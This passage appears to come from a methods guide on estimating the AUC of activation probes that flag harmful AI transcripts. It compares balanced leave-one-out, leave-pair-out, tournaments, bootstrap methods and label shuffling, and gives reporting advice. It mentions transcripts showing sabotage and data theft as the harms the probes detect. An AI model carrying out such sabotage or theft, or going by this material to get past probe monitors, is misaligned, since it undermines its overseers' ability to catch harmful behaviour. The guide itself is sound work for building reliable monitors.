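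The team could also pool the scores from the five folds to get a full ROC curve. Label-mean bias wouldn't affect this curve, but differences in scale between the five probes could, as in Forman and Scholz's text classification example. But in preliminary experiments on datasets with classes of nearly equal size, Tsamardinos and colleagues found that pooling and averaging performed similarly. Computing both the pooled AUC and the average AUC across folds takes no extra training, and a large gap between them is a reason not to trust the pooled curve.

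### Balanced leave-one-out

The algorithm that Parker and colleagues published in 2007 works with any stratified set of folds, including leave-one-out. It counts the examples of each class in every training set and finds the smallest count for each class. It then deletes random examples from the training sets until they all have those counts.

For leave-one-out on the team's data, the smallest training counts in any round are 4 harmful and 994 harmless transcripts. Each round therefore drops one random training transcript from the class opposite to that of the test transcript. Austin and colleagues provide a software package for their rebalanced version. Both versions extend to larger folds. With ten stratified folds of 100 transcripts, every probe would train on 4 harmful and 895 harmless transcripts.

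Tests on random data support the method. The negative-mean predictor, which gets a perfect AUC under ordinary leave-one-out, got 0.5 under the rebalanced version at every class balance Austin and colleagues tried. When Parker and colleagues shuffled the labels of their breast cancer data, balanced leave-one-out also gave an AUC of about 0.5. With the real labels and small samples, it gave higher AUCs than the other pooled methods, probably because its training sets were larger.

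Balancing the counts should also fix the midpoint problem in difference-of-means probes, because the harmful average always contains four transcripts, whichever transcript the team tests. Recomputing class weights in each fold can leave this problem unfixed.

The method needs 1,000 training runs, and in the 995 that test a harmless transcript, it leaves a fifth of the harmful examples out of training. It also still compares scores from different probes. In about four-fifths of the harmful-harmless pairs, the two probes were trained on different sets of four harmful transcripts, and the resulting noise pulls the AUC towards 0.5.

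An alarm threshold set on the balanced scores would be too low for the deployed probe. The training label mean is constant at 4/998, but the deployed probe's is 5/1,000, which is 0.22 higher in log-odds. In the one-feature model with a separation of 2, a threshold meant to give 1% false alarms would give 1.3%, or 11% with a shrinkage factor of 0.1. Stratified five-fold cross-validation avoids this because its training sets have the same label mean as the full dataset, so it may be better for choosing a threshold even if the balanced method is better for estimating AUC.

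If the labels are continuous, such as severity ratings, there may be no example whose removal exactly restores the mean. In that case, Austin and colleagues remove the example that brings the training mean closest to the overall mean without passing it. This reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it.

Balancing harmful and harmless examples doesn't balance the kinds of harm. Suppose three of the five harmful transcripts show sabotage and two show data theft. When the team tests the probe on one of the thefts, the probe trains on three sabotage transcripts and only one theft, whichever harmless transcripts the team drops. Parker and colleagues note that unidentified subclasses can cause a similar bias through the part of the score that depends on the input, and leave this problem to future research.

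### Leave-pair-out and the tournament

Leave-pair-out cross-validation trains a separate probe for every harmful-harmless pair, using the other 998 transcripts, and checks which of the two scores higher. In the notation used for leave-one-out, each comparison becomes

f₋ᵢⱼ(i) − f₋ᵢⱼ(j),

where f₋ᵢⱼ is the model trained without either transcript. Both scores contain the same intercept, which cancels. *A comparison of AUC estimators in small-sample studies* (2009) advocates the method for small datasets. *An experimental comparison of cross-validation techniques* reports that it is almost unbiased and that its variance is as low as that of the best alternatives.

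For leave-pair-out, the team would need 5 × 995 = 4,975 training runs, each with 4 harmful and 994 harmless transcripts. Balanced leave-one-out draws from the same training sets. When it tests harmful transcript i and happens to drop harmless transcript j, it trains the same model that leave-pair-out uses for that pair. But it scores only transcript i with that model, while leave-pair-out scores both, which removes the noise from comparing scores from different probes.

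Leave-pair-out gives an AUC but no ranking of all 1,000 transcripts, so the team can't draw a ROC curve or calculate average precision from it. Montoya Perez and colleagues solve this by treating the comparisons as a round-robin tournament. They hold out every possible pair, including pairs from the same class, and count how many comparisons each example wins:

S(i) = Σ H(f₋ᵢⱼ(i) − f₋ᵢⱼ(j)), summed over all other examples j.

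A tie counts as half a win, as in the AUC formula. Sorting the examples by number of wins gives the ranking. The team's 1,000 transcripts form 499,500 pairs, and a transcript that beats all others has 999 wins.

The comparisons can contradict each other, because each one uses a different model. Transcript A may beat B and B may beat C, while C beats A. Each then has one win from these three comparisons, and the tournament treats them as tied. A consistency coefficient falls from 1 when there are no such cycles to 0 when there are as many as possible. In simulations with 30 examples, ridge regression had a coefficient of at least 0.96. The nearest-neighbour classifier was generally less consistent, and its tournament AUC was slightly too low. On prostate scans, both classifiers had coefficients above 0.97, and the tournament AUC closely matched the leave-pair-out AUC. Montoya Perez and colleagues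 recommend checking that the two AUCs agree before using the tournament's ROC curve.

Even these methods were less reliable with very few positives. With ridge regression on the prostate data, both estimates were slightly inaccurate when the class sizes were very unequal, and the variance was highest when only 3 of the 30 examples were positive. Tournament scores also can't be used to set an alarm threshold, because they are counts of wins, which the deployed probe doesn't produce.

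A faster version sorts the transcripts with quicksort instead of comparing every pair. Quicksort picks one transcript, divides the others into those above and below it, and repeats this within each group. For 1,000 transcripts, it needs about 11,000 comparisons on average. *Quicksort leave-pair-out cross-validation for ROC curve analysis* reports that this method estimates AUCs and ROC curves as accurately as the full tournament.

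The table compares the costs, assuming that training a probe takes a tenth of a second and fine-tuning a language model takes ten minutes.

| Method | Harmful / harmless in training | Training runs | Time for a probe | Time for fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratified five-fold | 4 / 796 | 5 | 0.5 seconds | 50 minutes |
| Stratified five-fold, repeated 20 times | 4 / 796 | 100 | 10 seconds | 17 hours |
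| Balanced leave-one-out | 4 / 994 | 1,000 | 2 minutes | 7 days |
| Leave-pair-out | 4 / 994 | 4,975 | 8 minutes | 35 days |
| Quicksort leave-pair-out | 3–5 / 993–995 | about 11,000 | 18 minutes | 76 days |
| Tournament | 3–5 / 993–995 | 499,500 | 14 hours | 9.5 years |

Some linear probes don't need separate training runs at all. For ridge regression, let H be the matrix that turns the labels into fitted scores, and let a residual be a label minus its fitted score. After one fit to all the data, the residuals that a pair would have had if the model had never seen it are

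r₋ᵢⱼ = (I − Hᵢⱼ)⁻¹ rᵢⱼ,

where rᵢⱼ contains the pair's two ordinary residuals, Hᵢⱼ is the 2 × 2 block of H for that pair, and I is the 2 × 2 identity matrix. Each comparison then takes only a few multiplications, so a full tournament is practical. A difference-of-means probe is just as easy, because removing a transcript from a class average takes one subtraction. Logistic regression has no exact shortcut of this kind, but refitting it thousands of times is still feasible. Fine-tuned models have neither advantage, which makes five-fold cross-validation the realistic choice for them.

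### Repeated folds and the bootstrap

Repeating k-fold cross-validation with new random divisions and averaging all the AUCs reduces the noise from any single division. Repetition changes less than usual for the team, because each fold always contains one harmful transcript and the probe tested on it always trains on the other four. Only the harmless transcripts vary. After many repeats, the estimate is close to that of leave-pair-out with 796 harmless training examples instead of 994, and it requires a small fraction of the training runs.

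The bootstrap trains models on resamples drawn with replacement instead of on folds. The enhanced bootstrap computes each model's AUC twice, once on its resample and once on the original data. The average difference estimates the optimism, and the evaluator subtracts it from the AUC of a model trained and tested on all the data. The .632+ bootstrap instead takes a weighted average of that model's overoptimistic AUC and the AUC on examples left out of the resamples.

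Smith and colleagues compared these methods on their small Down syndrome and caesarean datasets. The table shows the direction of any significant systematic error and the standard deviation across 50 analyses of a single dataset that differed only in their random draws.

| Method | Systematic error, Down syndrome | Systematic error, caesarean | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Too low | Too low | 0 |
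| Leave-pair-out | None found | None found | 0 |
| Ten-fold, once | None found | None found | 0.035 and 0.042 |
| Ten-fold, repeated 20 times | None found | None found | 0.008 and 0.009 |
| Enhanced bootstrap, 200 resamples | None found | None found | 0.004 and 0.004 |

The zeros arise because leave-one-out and leave-pair-out involve no random draws. Both methods still have sampling error. A single split into two-thirds for training and one-third for testing had larger absolute errors than repeated ten-fold cross-validation, by a median of 0.025 for Down syndrome and 0.015 for caesarean delivery.

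Parker and colleagues found a smaller benefit from repetition. In their simulations, repeating ten-fold cross-validation ten times reduced the standard deviation of the AUC only moderately. The two findings are compatible because Smith and colleagues measured variation between runs on one dataset, which repetition can nearly eliminate, while Parker and colleagues drew new datasets, and most of their variation came from which samples they drew.

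Geroldinger and colleagues recommend four methods for estimating AUC: leave-pair-out cross-validation, repeated five-fold cross-validation, the enhanced bootstrap and the .632+ bootstrap. The four performed too similarly for them to choose a best one. For the discrimination slope, they recommend only leave-pair-out or five-fold cross-validation, because the two bootstrap methods sometimes performed poorly with ridge regression.

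Smith and colleagues got less favourable results for the bootstrap than Geroldinger and colleagues did. In simulations by Smith and colleagues with five or fewer events per predictor variable, the enhanced bootstrap tended to overestimate the AUC, especially when the true AUC was 0.71 or less. Repeated cross-validation and leave-pair-out tended to underestimate it, but by less. Geroldinger and colleagues, with 2.5 to 10 events per variable, found that the two bootstraps had the smallest overall error in almost every scenario.

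Separating bias from overall error resolves part of the conflict, because a biased estimate can have a small overall error if it varies little. Smith and colleagues also found lower overall errors for the bootstrap in their hardest simulations. Geroldinger and colleagues add that the .632+ bootstrap has an artificial advantage when the true AUC is 0.5 or slightly higher, because its estimate almost never falls below 0.5. Other methods also had smaller errors when Geroldinger and colleagues replaced every estimate below 0.5 with 0.5.

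Neither study settles the question for activation probes, which can have thousands of variables and five events. The enhanced bootstrap looks unsafe for such probes. Suppose a lightly penalised probe has learned nothing useful but separates its training data perfectly. Its AUC is 1 on the full dataset and on every resample, so the bootstrap estimate equals the resampled probes' average AUC on the original data. Each harmful transcript has a 63% chance of being in a resample, in which case the probe will rank it above nearly all the harmless ones. If the probe ranks the harmful transcripts left out of the resample at random, the estimate is about 0.63 × 1 + 0.37 × 0.5, or 0.82, for a probe whose true AUC is 0.5.

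The .632+ bootstrap is designed to correct for such heavy overfitting, but it has practical problems with only five harmful transcripts. About one resample in ten would include all five, leaving none in the left-out data to compute an AUC. Stratified resampling, which draws five times with replacement from the five harmful transcripts, would give an average of only 3.4 different ones for training. Parker and colleagues saw a small remaining bias with the stratified bootstrap in very small samples, and suggest that duplicates influence training less than new examples would. Repeated five-fold cross-validation or leave-pair-out is the safer choice for the team.

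### Rescaling the scores afterwards

The team could keep ordinary leave-one-out and correct the scores, either by subtracting the training log-odds from each held-out score or by standardising the score with the mean and standard deviation of the same probe's scores on its training data. Austin and colleagues tested standardisation on random data. It worked for logistic regression, whose AUCs were close to 0.5, but it inflated the AUC of a one-nearest-neighbour classifier at every class balance, to more than 0.8 when the classes were very unequal.

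The team's numbers show why. A one-nearest-neighbour classifier gives a transcript the label of the most similar training transcript, so its score is either 0 or 1. On its own training data it reproduces the labels, because each example is its own nearest neighbour. The mean of its training scores is therefore the training label mean, p, and their standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Standardising a score of 0 gives

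−√(p / (1 − p)).

Almost every transcript has a raw score of 0. Standardising changes that score to −0.063 if the held-out transcript is harmful and −0.071 if it is harmless, because p, the harmful share of the other 999 transcripts, is 4/999 in the first case and 5/999 in the second. This turns every tie at 0 between a harmful and a harmless transcript into a correct ranking. If the labels were random, the expected AUC would be about 0.995 instead of 0.5.

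The correction subtracts the training log-odds from each score, which works only if the original scores contain the shift caused by the training label mean. A difference-of-means probe without a midpoint has no such shift, so the correction would wrongly raise every harmful transcript's score by 0.22 relative to the harmless ones. If the probe's scores had the same spread as those in the one-feature model, a true AUC of 0.64 would become 0.75. Austin and colleagues advise against rescaling because they know of no general way to tell which models it is safe for.

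Instead of dropping a transcript, the team could replace each held-out one in training with a synthetic transcript of the same class. Every training set would then have five harmful examples, counting any synthetic one, but Austin and colleagues note that the method requires assumptions about what realistic new examples look like.

### Checking the procedure with shuffled labels

A team can test its own evaluation by randomly reassigning the five harmful labels among the 1,000 transcripts and repeating the whole procedure, including any choice of layer, features or penalty. The shuffled labels contain no information about the transcripts, so the mean AUC over many shuffles should be close to 0.5. A mean clearly below 0.5 suggests label-mean bias, and one clearly above it suggests that information about the test labels has leaked into training or model selection.

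One shuffle is weak evidence because, with 5 positives among 1,000 examples, the AUC of a random ranking has a standard deviation of 0.13. Averaging 100 shuffles reduces the standard error to 0.013, and averaging 500 reduces it to 0.006. Parker and colleagues used at least 500 for most of their experiments. In the same check on their breast cancer data, ordinary stratified ten-fold cross-validation kept some bias in small samples, while the balanced versions didn't. On 1,000 examples, 500 shuffles take 2,500 training runs with stratified five-fold cross-validation and 500,000 with leave-one-out.

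The mean AUC from the shuffles can't be used to correct the estimate. The bias is largest when there is no signal, so a mean of 0.40 doesn't imply that the AUC on the real labels is too low by 0.10. But the shuffles can help a team interpret a biased estimate it already has. If ordinary leave-one-out gives 0.45 on the real labels and almost always less than 0.30 on shuffled ones, the probe has detected a signal. The comparison is fair because the same procedure produced both results, though it doesn't give the true AUC.

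Shuffling individual labels can miss leakage between near-copies. A shuffle would usually give five paraphrases of one harmful prompt different labels, so recognising the prompt would no longer help the probe. If all the transcripts from a prompt share a label, the team should shuffle labels between prompts instead. Leakage would then push the mean above 0.5, and keeping each prompt's transcripts in one fold would bring it back down.

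### What a report should state

To judge the size of label-mean bias, a reader needs to know the number of examples (N), the number of positives (k), and whether the AUC is pooled or averaged. Forman and Scholz found that articles often omit the last of these. It also matters whether the folds were stratified, how many times the evaluator repeated the split, and whether related examples stayed in the same fold.

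The penalty can change the bias more than any of these, so evaluators should report its strength, how they chose it, and whether it applied to the intercept. They should also report whether the code recomputed class weights in every fold. Including the standard deviation of the held-out log-odds among harmless examples would let readers compare the spread of the scores directly with the gap.

An evaluation should also report how many settings were tried. Tsamardinos and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which choosing the best setting often inflated the AUC by 5 to 10 percentage points in samples of fewer than 100. They propose a correction that needs no new training. It resamples the held-out predictions, picks the best setting on each resample, and measures that setting on the examples left out of that resample. For AUC, the correction requires scores that are comparable between folds,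 so applying it to ordinary leave-one-out would not remove the label-mean bias.

The same kind of resampling gives a confidence interval. The evaluator resamples the held-out predictions 1,000 times, computes the AUC each time, sorts the results, and takes the 25th and 975th values as the ends of a 95% interval. After repeated cross-validation, all the predictions for one transcript must enter or leave a resample together, because they aren't independent. Tsamardinos and colleagues found these intervals accurate or slightly too wide on their datasets, but Montoya Perez and colleagues call proper confidence intervals for cross-validation a challenging problem.

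Five positives are too few for the method to be reliable. If all five outrank every harmless transcript, every resample has an AUC of 1, and the interval runs from 1 to 1. With so few positives, the report can simply list how many harmless transcripts rank above each harmful one, using a single probe's ranking within each fold. A team might write:

"We had 5 harmful and 995 harmless transcripts, each from a different prompt. We used stratified five-fold cross-validation, repeated 20 times, computed the AUC within each fold, and averaged the results. The probe was a logistic regression with an unpenalised intercept and no class weights, and we fixed its layer and ridge penalty in advance. The AUC was 0.92, with a Hanley-McNeil standard error of 0.08. When we shuffled the labels 500 times, the mean AUC was 0.50. In the first division into folds, the five harmful transcripts ranked below 0,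 1, 4, 15 and 60 of the 199 harmless transcripts in their respective folds."
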